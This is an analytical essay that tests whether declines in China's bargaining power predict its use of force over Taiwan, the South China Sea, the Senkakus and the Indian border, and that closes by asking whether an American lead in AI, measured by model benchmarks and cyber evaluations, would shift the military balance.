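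The disagreement matters for policy. If confidence is the main danger, Taiwan and the United States should make a Chinese victory look unlikely, and too much caution about provoking Beijing could make Xi more optimistic. If decline is the main danger, Beijing also needs to believe that it won't lose Taiwan by holding back. Responsible Statecraft's *Warnings of an imminent Chinese invasion of Taiwan miss the mark* (2021) made this case against Mastro, arguing that deterrence must come with reassurance that Washington won't push for Taiwan's independence.

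Mastro recommends strengthening American forces without changing American policy on Taiwan's status. This would avoid the political acts that alarmed Beijing in 1995. But Fravel also lists a rival's new capabilities for fighting over the disputed area as a sign of decline. The same deployment could make Beijing less confident of winning now and more worried about its chances later. Which effect is stronger probably depends on whether China thinks it can catch up.

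### Reputation and cost

A government may also use force to influence states that are watching. Ketian Zhang argues this in *Cautious Bully* (2019), a study of the South China Sea from 1990 to 2015. She defines coercion as threatening or taking negative actions to change another state's behavior. This includes military force short of war, economic sanctions, and "gray-zone" coercion, in which civilian agencies use physical violence. For example, Chinese law enforcement ships rammed Vietnamese vessels in 2014 in a dispute over an oil rig.

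Zhang argues that China coerces when it has a strong need to show resolve and the economic cost is low. When the need and the cost are both high, it coerces only over the issues it considers most important. It avoids military means when they might lead its target to cooperate more closely with other states, especially the United States.

To measure the need for resolve, she counted the other claimants' challenges, such as occupying a reef or exploring for oil. She also read 11,621 news agency reports to see how much attention the challenges received, leaving out irrelevant ones and those about China's own coercion. For economic cost, she used trade figures and the views of Chinese officials and analysts.

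| Period | Need to show resolve | Economic cost | China's behavior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1990s | High | Low | Coercion, some of it military |
| 2000–06 | Low | High | No coercion |
| 2007–15 | High | Low | Frequent coercion, none of it military |

China used military coercion when it was weaker and stopped when it grew stronger, the opposite of what an offensive realist would expect. But the table doesn't fully test Zhang's explanation, because the need for resolve and the economic cost always changed together, in ways that favored the same outcome. The comparison therefore can't show whether economic cost had any effect of its own. The evidence that the cost was high in 2000–06 is also fairly weak. Zhang says the trade figures don't show it, so she relies on China's effort to create a free trade zone with Southeast Asia.

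*Is China an Exception to the Commercial Peace?* (Jiakun Jack Zhang, 2018) casts further doubt on whether economic ties restrain China's use of force. Zhang compiled data on China's foreign relations from 1949 to 2016 and tested whether trade dependence made China more or less likely to initiate militarized disputes and economic sanctions. He concludes that economic ties can create new areas of cooperation but do not restrain military force once a crisis is under way. Both Zhangs could be right if economic costs discourage milder coercion but matter less when leaders are already considering force.

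The challenges Ketian Zhang describes are largely events that Fravel would count as decline. In the early 1990s, for instance, the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, a state research institute, said in internal reports that rivals had begun to "carve up" the Spratlys because China had not asserted its rights since 1988. This makes decline a more likely motive for occupying Mischief Reef. If China's leaders shared the institute's view, which the reports don't establish, ten of the sixteen uses of force would fit Fravel's pattern.

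The two explanations differ on the intended audience. Fravel mostly describes China sending a signal to its opponent in the dispute. Zhang thinks China punishes one claimant to warn the others, so a widely reported challenge matters more than a quiet one that harms China just as much. Policy analysts and scholars in China told her the same thing, citing the proverb about killing the chicken to scare the monkey. Several interviews and the written reports are consistent with her explanation, although people may describe a policy this way because it sounds firm.

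Fravel argues against the reputation explanation. China has had more territorial conflicts than any other state since the Second World War, so it had the most to gain from looking tough, yet it made concessions to many neighbors in the early 1960s. Zhang's version of the explanation partly avoids this problem because she expects coercion only when challenges are numerous or prominent. But India was challenging China in those same years, and Beijing still made concessions to other neighbors.

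Zhang's main advantage is that she can explain China's choice of methods. After 2007, rivals were challenging China again and its navy was stronger than ever. China should have been ready to fight if motive and capability were what mattered, but it used coast guard ships and sanctions. She attributes this to the risk of drawing in outside powers. Fravel could answer that China no longer needed military force to halt its decline, much as in 1986 it only occupied a post and matched India's deployments. Zhang also notes that China sometimes acted without a specific challenge, as when it built up land in the South China Sea in 2015. Opportunity could explain that better than either decline or reputation.

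A related explanation is rivalry, in which a state attacks disputed land to pressure its opponent over something else. Fravel accepts that rivalry explains the assaults on Vietnamese hilltops, which are three of the four cases that clearly don't fit decline, and that it was an additional factor at Zhenbao. He doubts that it explains much more, because China would then have had reason to use force more often against Taiwan, Japan and other American partners before its relations with Washington improved in the 1970s.

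### Domestic unrest and mobilization

Leaders can use a foreign crisis to distract the public from trouble at home (diversionary war) or to win support for a domestic program (mobilization). Mao used mobilization in 1958, when he timed the shelling of Jinmen to rally support for the Great Leap Forward. Fravel finds no other case like it.

If diversion were common, China should have used force more often during domestic trouble. Fravel's four episodes of regime insecurity cover roughly 1959–62 and 1989–99, or 15 of the 57 years from 1949 to 2005. Those years make up about 26 percent of the period, and four of the sixteen uses of force, or 25 percent, began in them. Adding the most chaotic years of the Cultural Revolution, 1966–69, raises the shares to 33 percent of the years and 38 percent of the uses of force. By contrast, in most of the disputes where China compromised, it did so during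 the four episodes.

With only sixteen cases, this count could easily miss a small effect. It also doesn't rule out that unrest mattered in individual cases, since unrest may have made Chinese leaders more sensitive to decline. But the border settlements of the early 1960s suggest that unrest alone did not lead China to fight.

### Status and the statistical studies

The political scientist Alastair Iain Johnston used a much larger set of cases in *China's Militarized Interstate Dispute Behaviour 1949–1992* (1998), drawn from the Correlates of War list of militarized disputes. The list covers 2,042 disputes worldwide since the early nineteenth century and includes threats and displays of force as well as fighting. Johnston scored the violence of each side's behavior by multiplying its level of hostility (1 to 5) by a number for its most serious action (1 to 21), so the highest possible score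 was 105. A threat to impose a blockade scored 4.

Johnston found that China reached higher levels of hostility and violence than average. Differences this large would arise by chance about once in 80 times for hostility and once in 500 for violence. The United States was in more disputes but scored below average on both measures. Johnston cautions that being in many disputes doesn't mean a country is aggressive, because his count includes disputes other states started. For the same reason, these results can't show whether China fought while rising or declining.

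Part of the difference may come from what China was fighting over. In *Territorial Disputes and the Probability of War, 1816-1992*, Vasquez and Henehan (2001) generally found that disputes over territory were more likely to lead to war than disputes over policies or governments, even after accounting for the period and whether the states were major powers. A country with as many contested borders as China would tend to have more violent disputes even if its leaders were no more willing to fight than those of other countries.

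Johnston also tested several possible causes. Measures of domestic unrest from the previous year accounted for about 29 percent of the variation in China's behavior. Unrest could make a government either more or less willing to fight, so this result doesn't necessarily support diversion. Fravel cites this part of the study as evidence against diversion. The weight of military spending in China's overall power accounted for about 24 percent, which could mean that a militarized state gets into more disputes or that a state arms because it expects them.

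Status is another possible cause. A government that receives less respect than it thinks it deserves may use force to demand recognition. Johnston cites a conversation in July 1958, a month before the shelling of Jinmen, in which Mao complained to the Soviet ambassador that Moscow looked down on China. Status could help explain both that crisis and the decision to confront the Soviet Union in 1969. It can't easily explain why China settled with Burma but fought India, since China's standing in the world was much the same in both disputes.

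Johnston measured status by China's share of the major powers' combined strength. He warned that this measure would stop working if Chinese expectations rose faster than Chinese power. A much stronger China could then be more dissatisfied than a weak one, so its growth since the 1990s doesn't show that it has become less dissatisfied.

Ketian Zhang cites a cross-national study by Chong Chen, which finds that weaker states are more likely to start territorial disputes if stronger states have given way before. This supports her view that governments have reason to worry about looking weak. Like the work by Hensel and Huth that Fravel cites, Chen's study is about which side is weaker. A state can be weak without getting weaker, so these findings support the decline explanation only indirectly.

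A direct test would need yearly figures for every dispute, showing each side's share of the disputed land and the forces it could use there. Researchers could then check whether the side whose bargaining power had been declining was more likely to use force. National military and economic totals would be a poor substitute, because they can rise while a state's bargaining power in a dispute falls.

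## Can decline predict force in advance?

Nine of China's sixteen uses of force clearly followed a decline in its bargaining power, but a forecaster needs to know how often force follows a decline. Decline is an excellent warning sign if China suffered only about nine declines between 1949 and 2005, but if it suffered ninety, force followed only one in ten. Fravel examines some periods when China didn't use force, mainly over Taiwan and on the Indian border. He set out to explain decisions to use force, though, so he doesn't list every decline that wasn't followed by force.

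### Reading decline after the event

Much of the best evidence of decline reached outsiders decades after the events. Fravel takes Mao's remarks to the Politburo in July 1954 from Chinese books published in 1994 and 2000. General Lei's memoir, a source for 1958 and 1962, came out in 1997, and Admiral Liu's in 2004. In the summer of 1954, an outside analyst would have known about the talks on a defense treaty and could have read "We Must Liberate Taiwan" in the *People's Daily* of July 23. That was a real warning, but Beijing has also made threats it didn't carry out, as in 1999.

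People who write about a war afterwards also have reason to stress what the enemy did first. Chinese military histories call the 1962 war with India and the 1974 battle for the Paracels "counterattacks in self-defense". India did set up posts and South Vietnam did send patrols, but a historian will probably find more complaints about an opponent's gains before a war than before a quiet year, because generals' memoirs rarely cover quiet years.

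Knowing the outcome can also affect how an analyst labels an event. In 2002 the Japanese government leased three privately owned islands in the Senkakus, and in 2005 it took over a lighthouse that activists had built there. In *Explaining China's Escalation over the Senkaku (Diaoyu) Islands* (2016), Fravel lists these steps among the things that kept the dispute calm, because they helped Japan keep its citizens away. In 2012 the government bought three islands, partly to keep them from a nationalist politician, and Fravel describes the purchase as a challenge to China's claim. Both descriptions match Beijing's reactions. But an analyst with only Fravel's list of seven signs of decline might have counted all three actions as administrative steps that strengthened Japan's control, and expected trouble each time.

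Another reason peace is harder to explain than war is that, as Fravel acknowledges, several causes may each be enough to produce it. He offers four reasons why China and Japan have not fought over the Senkakus. The American alliance with Japan deters China, and Japan's unbroken administration of the islands would make China look like the aggressor. Beijing has also wanted a reputation as a benign power, and both governments have tried to manage the dispute. China could therefore lose ground there without fighting, and the lack of fighting would be weak evidence about whether decline matters.

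### Seven alarms over Taiwan

Fravel's account of the Taiwan dispute allows a rough count of how often decline leads to force, though he doesn't calculate this himself. The account contains seven episodes in which Beijing had reason to think its position was getting worse.

| Episode | What alarmed Beijing | What Washington did | Did China use force? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1954 | A coming defense treaty | Went ahead | Yes |
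| 1958 | Missiles on Taiwan, failed talks | Went ahead | Yes |
| 1962 | Nationalist plans to invade | Refused to support them | No |
| 1981–82 | Possible sale of an advanced fighter | Agreed to limit arms sales | No |
| 1995 | A visa for Taiwan's president | Granted it | Yes |
| 1999 | Lee's "special state-to-state" remark | Restated its one-China policy | No |
| 2002 | Chen's "one country on each side" remark | Said it did not support independence | No |

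China used force in three of the seven episodes. It did so every time Washington went ahead and never when Washington held back. If the three uses of force had fallen at random among the seven episodes, the chance of this exact split would be 1 in 35.

The result depends heavily on which episodes are counted. In 1992 President George H.W. Bush went ahead with the F-16 sale over Beijing's objections. If that counts as an eighth episode, China used force in three of eight, or 38 percent, and in three of the four where Washington went ahead. The probability of a split at least this favorable to the argument arising by chance rises to 1 in 14. President George W. Bush approved another large package, including destroyers and submarines, in April 2001, and China did not use force then either. Adding that sale reduces the rates to three of nine overall and three of five when Washington went ahead.

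Fravel would probably not treat the F-16 sale as a separate episode, since he describes it as an early part of the decline that led to the missile tests of 1995–96. That connection is reasonable in hindsight, but anyone who predicted force in the fall of 1992 would have been wrong for almost three years.

Even the original split is of limited use for prediction, because Washington responds after the alarm. An analyst could have used the pattern to advise the White House that reassurance would lower the risk of a crisis, but could not have predicted a crisis without knowing what the White House would do. These rates may not hold in other disputes, since no outside power had as much influence over India in 1962 as Washington had over Taiwan.

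### Fravel's outlook in 2008

Events since 2008 are a fairer test because Fravel could not have fitted his argument to them. He ended his article by assessing the six disputes that China had not settled.

| Dispute | Fravel's view in 2008 | Main events since | Force by his definition? |
|---|---|---|---|
| India border | Effectively neutralized | Deadly clash and occupation of disputed land, 2020 | Yes |
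| Bhutan border | Effectively neutralized | Standoff with Indian troops, 2017 | No |
| Paracels | Conflict much less likely | Ships rammed near a Chinese oil rig, 2014 | No |
| Spratlys | Conflict much less likely | Island-building from 2013, coast guard violence | Probably not |
| Senkakus | Volatile | Regular Chinese patrols since 2012 | No |
| Taiwan | Most prone to conflict | Large exercises since 2022 | Borderline |

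Fravel's account did badly at predicting where China would use force. The clearest case came on the Indian border, which he thought agreements had made safe, while China and Japan have not fought over the Senkakus. His account looks better on what set off each crisis, since in several disputes China was responding to the kind of step he lists as a sign of decline.

### The Senkakus, 2010–13

In September 2010 a Chinese fishing boat collided with two Japanese coast guard ships near the islands. Japan usually deported intruders within about 48 hours, but this time it arrested the captain and held him under Japanese law. Fravel argues that Beijing saw this as a new assertion of sovereignty. China summoned the Japanese ambassador six times, froze high-level exchanges and arrested four Japanese nationals. It may also have slowed exports of rare earth metals, though Japanese customs data don't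 clearly show this. Japan released the captain after seventeen days.

The 2012 crisis began when Shintaro Ishihara, the governor of Tokyo, started raising money to buy three of the islands. Prime Minister Yoshihiko Noda decided that the national government should buy them instead, hoping to neutralize the issue. The United States strongly advised against this, and China's president, Hu Jintao, appealed to Noda in person two days before the sale. Chinese government ships had previously entered the waters within twelve nautical miles of the islands only four times, but they made 66 patrols there in the year after the sale.

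The direction of Beijing's response fits Fravel's argument well. So does the timing, because the Communist Party was choosing new leaders that autumn and was already dealing with the downfall of Bo Xilai, a member of the Politburo. But it would have been hard to predict that the sale of the islands would be the trigger. In 2008 Fravel had warned about Japanese military facilities on the islands, and Japan built none. Japan already controlled the islands, so the sale changed neither the share of land it held nor the local military balance. Fravel says Beijing was legally wrong to think the sale strengthened Japan's claim, and some people in Japan expected China to accept the sale.

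The patrols also did more than restore what China thought it had lost. They gave it a presence near the islands that it had never had, and Fravel says one of China's aims was to strengthen its claim. He thinks this created a new stability, because a stronger position gave China less reason to use force. After October 2013, patrols within twelve miles of the islands fell to about three a month. Fravel warned in 2016 that private activists or a growing naval presence could still undermine this stability, but the two countries have not fought there since.

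### Coast guards and new islands

In 2012 China took control of Scarborough Shoal, which is not among Fravel's 23 disputes, without firing a shot. That April, a Philippine warship inspected Chinese fishing boats there and found giant clams, coral and live sharks. Two Chinese patrol ships then moved between the warship and the boats to prevent arrests. This was a change of policy, according to Shuxian Luo's chapter in *China's Military Decision-making in Times of Crisis and Conflict* (Kamphausen 2023). China had previously told its detained fishermen to wait patiently while diplomats negotiated their release.

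During the standoff, China held up shipments of Philippine bananas and pineapples, suspended tours and announced a fishing ban. These measures were fairly mild, and Chinese tourist arrivals in the Philippines still rose by 3 percent that year. The United States proposed that both sides withdraw. Philippine ships left in June, but China kept control of the shoal.

Decline explains only part of this. Luo says that the Philippines was too weak to change the local military balance, though it threatened to take the dispute to an international tribunal, which could have undermined China's legal claim. Beijing also had an opportunity, because Washington would not say whether its defense treaty with the Philippines covered the disputed area and the other Southeast Asian governments stayed quiet. In July 2016 a tribunal ruled that China had no legal basis for claiming historic rights across most of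 the South China Sea. China did not respond with force, although the ruling was a much larger political setback than the 2012 inspection.

By Fravel's rules, Scarborough probably doesn't count as a use of force, because China relied on civilian patrol ships and put no garrison on the reef. Yet China gained control of the reef, which is more than it achieved by shelling Jinmen. According to Luo, China used mainly its navy in twentieth-century maritime disputes but has since put law enforcement ships in front and kept the navy over the horizon. Chinese planners think this carries less risk of escalation. A definition based on battalions and their naval equivalents therefore misses more of what China does at sea now than it would have in 1974 or 1988.

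The Spratlys raise the same difficulty. From late 2013, China dredged sand to enlarge the seven reefs it had occupied in 1988 and 1994, and built airfields on three of them. It garrisoned no new reefs, so Fravel was right in a narrow sense that the 2002 declaration would restrain it. But he also expected a stronger position to make China more confident about negotiating, and it became more coercive instead. In June 2024, Chinese coast guard crews carrying knives and axes boarded Philippine navy boats near Second Thomas Shoal, and a Filipino sailor lost a thumb.

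Since 2021, Vietnam has carried out its own large dredging program on the features it holds in the South China Sea. This means a rival is fortifying its positions in a dispute where China has used force before. China has the ships to respond but has not used them against Vietnam's new islands. The case is useful because a history of China's uses of force would leave it out.

### Doklam and Galwan

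In June 2017 Chinese soldiers began extending a road on the Doklam plateau, which both China and Bhutan claim. Indian troops crossed the border to stop them because India feared for the narrow strip of land nearby connecting its northeast to the rest of the country. The standoff lasted more than ten weeks and ended when both sides pulled back. In Fravel's terms, India and Bhutan's bargaining power was declining at first, and India acted to prevent this. China then suffered a setback when foreign troops blocked construction on land it claimed, but it did not fight.

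The Lowy Institute's *Crisis after Crisis* reports that three years later, starting in May 2020, Chinese troops moved into several areas of the western sector that India had customarily controlled. They advanced several kilometers down the Galwan Valley and blocked an Indian road under construction. About 100 kilometers away, they seized an eight-kilometer-wide stretch of the shore of Pangong Lake, according to The China Story's *The Sino-Indian Border Crisis*. On June 15, hundreds of soldiers fought in the valley with stones and metal-studded rods. Twenty Indian soldiers died, the first deaths on the border since 1975.

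The Galwan clash meets Fravel's definition of the use of force. According to an American congressional report quoted in Asianet Newsable's *China planned Galwan Valley clash*, China may have had 1,000 soldiers in the valley the week before the clash, which is more than a battalion. China also occupied disputed land, so a smaller clash would have counted too.

The agreements that had reassured Fravel in 2008 affected how the two armies fought more than whether they fought. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Massif Brawl* (2020) points out that the soldiers used rods and stones because the agreements forbade firearms near the line that separates the two sides. The agreements did not stop either country from building roads. India had reopened old landing grounds and in 2019 finished a road parallel to the line, and Fravel told The Hindu that competition over infrastructure had sparked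 the standoff. When commanders met on June 6, China reportedly asked India to stop building near the line, according to the Heritage Foundation's *The Simmering Boundary*. That request supports Fravel's explanation.

Fravel also came close to warning of the deadly clash. His article *India's New Roads Strengthen Its Position, Anger China* had appeared by June 3, twelve days before it. He wrote that Beijing might feel it had to take a hard line if it feared looking weak or distracted during the coronavirus pandemic, and he compared this with China's fears in 1962. The standoff had already begun, so he was predicting how far it might go, not that it would begin.

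The infrastructure explanation doesn't account for why the clash happened in 2020. Indian construction had also set off standoffs in the mid-2010s, and those ended without deaths. China had been building along the border too, so it isn't obvious that its position was getting worse relative to India's. The pandemic may have made Beijing more sensitive, as Fravel suggests, but it also distracted India, which could have made 2020 look like a good time to advance. The congressional report concluded that China's exact motives were unclear.

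### Taiwan since 2016

Taiwan's voters elected Tsai Ing-wen of the Democratic Progressive Party in 2016, and the party has held the presidency since. Beijing cut off official contact with her government. The United States sold Taiwan more weapons and sent more senior visitors. By Fravel's list of signs, Beijing's bargaining power declined over this decade, yet China had not attacked Taiwan by early October 2026.

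China came closest to using force in August 2022, when Nancy Pelosi, the speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. It held live-fire exercises around the island, sent aircraft across the median line of the strait and suspended several military dialogues with Washington. The White House had restated its one-China policy but had not prevented the visit. If the missile tests of March 1996 count as force, there is a good case for counting these exercises too, since China warned ships and aircraft away from areas on every side of the island. Including them would weaken the pattern in the Taiwan count, because a public reassurance did not prevent them.

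China repeated such exercises in 2023, 2024 and 2025. If all of them count as force, Fravel's argument looks better supported, because force becomes frequent in a dispute he called dangerous. But it also becomes less useful, because a forecaster could predict "some force" each year and nearly always be right without knowing whether to expect a war.

A future crisis could be even harder to classify. In *The Real Threat to Taiwan*, Freymann (2026) imagines dozens of Chinese coast guard ships starting "routine customs inspections" of merchant vessels bound for Taiwan's main ports. The inspections might have the same effect as a blockade, which Fravel counts as force, while Beijing called them law enforcement. To test the argument fairly, an analyst would have to decide now whether such an operation counts as force.

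The direction of the trend is also unclear. *Trump's Taiwan Gamble* argues that a transactional American policy can speed up arms deliveries to Taiwan while making American commitments look negotiable. Faster deliveries would worsen the local military balance for Beijing, but commitments that look negotiable would raise its hopes of getting Taiwan without a war. An outside observer can't easily tell which matters more to Xi.

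### A peaking China and a closing window

The best-known recent forecasts apply the decline argument to China as a whole. Brands and Beckley (2021), in *China Is a Declining Power*, argue that China's relative power is peaking and will soon fade, and that this makes war a real possibility. Their main historical cases are Germany in 1914 and Japan in 1941. In Responsible Statecraft's (2022) summary, both were rising powers that started to lose ground and chose war because they expected their position to worsen.

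Beckley, in *The Peril of Peaking Powers*, extends the argument to the past 150 years. He argues that long periods of fast growth gave countries the means to disrupt the world, and a lasting slowdown then gave them a motive to expand. This avoids one weakness of the decline argument, since a country that has just finished a long boom is likely to have the forces it needs. But it faces the same selection problem as Fravel's study, so any count has to include countries that slowed down and did not attack. Japan's economy stalled after 1990, but the country did not turn to military expansion. The Soviet Union stagnated in the 1980s, then withdrew from Afghanistan and gave up control over its allies in Eastern Europe.

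The "closing window" argument that FPRI published in 2025 cites China's fertility rate of below 1.1, youth unemployment above 20 percent and heavy debt. On this view, Xi might "gamble for resurrection", taking a great risk because he expects to lose anyway. The argument describes two dangers: a "war of necessity", in which China attacks before it is ready for fear of running out of time, and a "war of choice", in which it waits until its forces are at their best. Both are plausible, but together they cover an attack at almost any date, and years of peace would fit too, because China might still be preparing.

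*Don't Be Distracted by Alarmism Over a Diversionary War* (2023) similarly complains that hawkish commentators predicted aggression when China's economy was growing quickly and again when growth slowed. This is a little unfair to Brands and Beckley, who explain why a slowdown after rapid growth should be more dangerous than either growth or weakness alone. But they would still need to specify what China would do differently if their theory were wrong.

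Fravel takes a narrower position in *The Myth of Chinese Diversionary War* (2023). He doubts that a slowing economy would lead China to start a war as a distraction, but expects it to make leaders more sensitive to outside challenges, so the danger depends on what other states do. *Don't Panic About Taiwan* (Foreign Affairs, 2023) uses his findings to argue against the closing-window view, noting that China has seldom launched military operations when it was weak at home. This record is more reassuring about unprovoked attacks than about crises like those of 1962 and 2012, when a rival acted while Beijing was in trouble.

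Other scholars expect more diversion. Brookings' *Diversionary aggression in Chinese foreign policy* predicts that Xi will start international conflicts to protect himself from elite rivals, and estimates that diversion may account for as much as 40 percent of the conflict China initiates with the United States. These claims need not contradict Fravel if "conflict" includes threats and diplomatic disputes, which are much less risky for a worried leader than a war.

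None of the main forecasts of war over Taiwan has come true, but most of their deadlines have not passed. In March 2021 Admiral Philip Davidson, then the American commander in the Indo-Pacific, told the Senate that the threat to Taiwan would become manifest within six years. In *US China Competition Enters Decade of Max Danger*, Collins and Erickson (2021) wrote that Xi would probably seek a major achievement on Taiwan by the end of the decade unless others deterred him. If the decade passes quietly, their forecast could still have been right, because deterrence may have worked.

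Years without a war should still lower one's estimate of the risk, but slowly. Suppose, for illustration, that in the fall of 2021 someone thought the annual risk of war over Taiwan was equally likely to be 20 percent or 5 percent. The chance of five years without a war is 33 percent at the higher risk and 77 percent at the lower one. After five such years, that person should now be about 70 percent confident in the lower figure.

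A forecast is easier to check when it names conditions that an analyst can follow separately. Foreign Affairs' *Will China Escalate* (2025) forecast a rising risk of a military crisis over Taiwan during the following four years. It said the risk could increase sharply if China narrowed the military gap with the United States, saw the world as indifferent to Taiwan, lost patience with peaceful methods and expected more pro-Taiwan leaders in Washington and Taipei. The first two conditions concern opportunity, while the last two are closer to decline.

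Conditions also matter because a policy meant to lower the risk of war can raise it. FPRI recommends slowing China's military progress by restricting its access to semiconductors, AI and quantum technology, so that China is never ready for a war of choice. If the restrictions work, they also give Beijing more reason to fear that its position will keep getting worse, and that fear is supposed to lead to a war of necessity. FPRI relies on deterrence and face-saving ways out to contain that danger. Whether these would be enough depends on how much Chinese leaders think the technology matters to the disputes they care about.

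## Would an American AI lead weaken Beijing's bargaining power?

An American AI lead would weaken Beijing's bargaining power over Taiwan only if someone used it to build forces that could fight there. Fravel measures bargaining power by how much of the disputed land each side controls and by the local military balance, and a better model in an American laboratory changes neither.

An American AI lead might match only one of Fravel's seven signs of decline, a rival's development of new capabilities for fighting over the disputed area. A drone that can sink landing craft in the Taiwan Strait clearly fits that sign, but a model that writes software or proves theorems doesn't, at least until someone uses it to build something like the drone. The other six signs don't fit because an AI lead doesn't involve moving troops, fortifying an island, putting forces in a more threatening posture, making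 a declaration about Taiwan's status, building there or holding an election.

In Fravel's account, an American lead in AI could worsen a decline in Beijing's bargaining power that was already under way, but it would not start one. Taiwan's factories make most of the world's most advanced chips, so the growth of AI has made the island more valuable. Beijing might also react more strongly to an arms sale to Taiwan if it felt it was falling behind in technology.

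In Christensen's broader version, a lasting American lead could count as decline by itself, because it would worsen China's overall position. But if Chinese models were seven months behind in 2023 and are still seven months behind now, China's relative position in AI has not obviously worsened. It would worsen if the lag grew, or if armed forces came to depend on AI so much that the same lag put China at a greater military disadvantage.

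### How far behind are Chinese models?

Most estimates put the best Chinese models four to nine months behind the best American ones, but they measure different things. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, compares the two countries on an index that combines scores from many tests. It also measures how far open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, trail closed ones. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has estimated the gap between open-weight and closed models on cyber tasks, and NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before* reports the result.

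The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the American counterpart of AISI, tested one Chinese model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, in five fields, according to The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race*. Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%* gives Bloomberg Intelligence's figures for the LiveBench benchmark. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* has the most recent scores, from an index by the company Artificial Analysis.

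| Comparison | Period | Lag | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, Chinese and American models | 2023 to about the start of 2026 | 7 months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 | Most models from 2026 |
| Epoch AI, open-weight and closed models | Since January 2026 | 4 months on average | The developer's country |
| UK AISI, open-weight models on cyber tasks | Mid-2026 | 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 for most of 2025 | Other skills |
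| CAISI, five fields | Spring 2026 | About 8 months | Every Chinese model but one |
| Bloomberg Intelligence, LiveBench | Early October 2026 | 3 percent, down from 15 percent earlier in the year | How long catching up would take |
| Artificial Analysis index | Late November 2026 | 47 points against 65, or 28 percent | How long catching up would take |

Epoch's four-month lag is the smallest in the table, but it isn't an estimate for China. Chinese companies make the strongest open-weight models, yet they also keep some models closed, such as Alibaba's Qwen 4.

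The number of months also depends on how one counts. Epoch AI found that open-weight models trailed by four months and by 8 points on its index. But it also estimates that the best score has been rising by 14 points a year, and at that rate 8 points would take almost seven months. The two figures may differ because progress was faster in 2026. They may also differ because companies release models only every few weeks or months, so two models rarely have the same score. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the pseudonymous analyst scaling01 explains that one can then count from the next American model above the Chinese one, from the next one below, or from a smooth trend line, and each method gives a different answer.

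The two percentages are even harder to compare, although less than two months separate them. In that time, Anthropic released a stronger model, Claude Fable 5.2, and Artificial Analysis added tests on which Chinese models do worse. Caixin Global (2026) reported in April that Stanford University's AI Index also gave a low figure for the gap, 2.7 percent.

The best single estimate of China's AI lag behind the US is probably six or seven months. Tom's Hardware cites an Epoch comparison of two recent models that gives that figure, though it says the lag could reach nine months. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* estimates six and a half months from dozens of tests.

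The gap in computing power is much larger. 80,000 Hours puts the American total at roughly 16 times China's. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) finds that in 2025 Anthropic alone spent over ten times as much on computing as two leading Chinese developers, MiniMax and Zhipu, combined. According to Tom's Hardware, Huawei's coming Ascend 950DT chip can do 2 quadrillion low-precision calculations a second, while Nvidia's Rubin R200 can do 50 quadrillion when running a model. Smuggling makes China's total hard to know. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, mentions trade data suggesting that $3 billion worth of chips reached China through Malaysia.

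This shortage of chips could matter more to an army than a few months' lag in AI models' test scores. Even with an equally good model, a country with far fewer chips can run fewer copies of it to look for flaws in enemy software or design weapons.

These figures don't measure military use. They also cover only models that outsiders could test, and a developer may have a stronger model it hasn't released.

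### From a better model to the local military balance

*Superpowers and AGI* (2026), by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, examines what the United States or China would gain from artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as AI that performs at a human level on a wide variety of tasks. It concludes that building AGI would not automatically bring dominance. The country would have to apply it to specific tasks at a lower cost than the alternatives, and this would sometimes fail.

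The speed of that conversion can matter more than the lag between models. If Chinese models are seven months behind and both armed forces need three years to turn a new model into a weapon in the field, the United States would have the weapon seven months earlier. If China needed only two years, it would have the weapon five months before the United States.

Cyber operations are probably the fastest route, and the only one with direct tests of American and Chinese models. In July 2026, AISI and CAISI published their assessment of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. They used a benchmark that measures whether a model can turn a vulnerability it has been shown into a working attack, according to NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that Kimi K3 scored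 32.2 percent, while the leading American models averaged 76.2 percent. The American models gained full control of the target in 20 of 41 tasks, and Kimi K3 did so in none.

The institutes also simulated a 32-step attack on a corporate network. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, and the leading American models reached step 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, so its main weakness there was reliability. Nobody was defending the network, and the institutes had switched off the American models' safeguards.

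A Chinese military network would be a much harder target. American operators would have to get in, stay hidden until a war began, and then disable something that mattered that day, such as the system for loading landing ships. Existing cyber units could start using a better model within weeks, so the model might affect the military balance within months. The advantage could also disappear quickly, since defenders fix the flaws they find and Chinese models may reach the same level six months later.

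Surveillance and targeting would probably take longer. A better model could help analysts find ships and mobile missile launchers in satellite images and radar data. But the United States would also need sensors in the right places, communications that work despite jamming, and enough missiles to hit what it found. Where it already has these, new software might help within a year or two. Otherwise it would have to wait for new satellites and missiles. China could use similar software to find American aircraft carriers, and we can learn almost nothing from the comparisons in the table about which side is better at this.

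Autonomous weapons depend even more on manufacturing. In *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, Goldstein and Salib (2025) imagine a country with AGI deploying millions of combat drones, each with an AI pilot as skilled as a famous fighter ace. Someone would have to build those drones, test them against jamming, and store them on Taiwan before a war made deliveries dangerous. A few thousand might take a year or two, and millions would take much longer. The drones would also need models small enough to run on board, so a lead in the largest models would help only indirectly. According to Caixin Global's summary of the AI Index, the United States leads in models and China leads in robots. The summary also says robots succeed at only 12 percent of real-world tasks, which suggests that skill on a computer doesn't transfer easily to physical machines.

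Economic growth is the slowest way an American AI lead could weaken Beijing's bargaining power. If AI added two percentage points a year to American growth and nothing to China's, the American economy would be about 10 percent larger after five years than it otherwise would have been. Washington would still have to spend some of that gain on forces for the western Pacific. The evidence for faster growth is thin so far, and The Decoder points out that businesses have no reliable way to measure what they gain from AI. China might also get more use out of slightly weaker models if they are cheaper. In CAISI's tests, DeepSeek V4 cost less than a comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks.

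### China's nuclear retaliatory force

AI could change the balance over Taiwan without new weapons on the island if it threatened China's ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons. That ability makes it very dangerous for the United States to escalate a war over Taiwan. If American leaders thought they could destroy almost all of China's nuclear weapons and intercept the rest, they would have less to fear from intervening.

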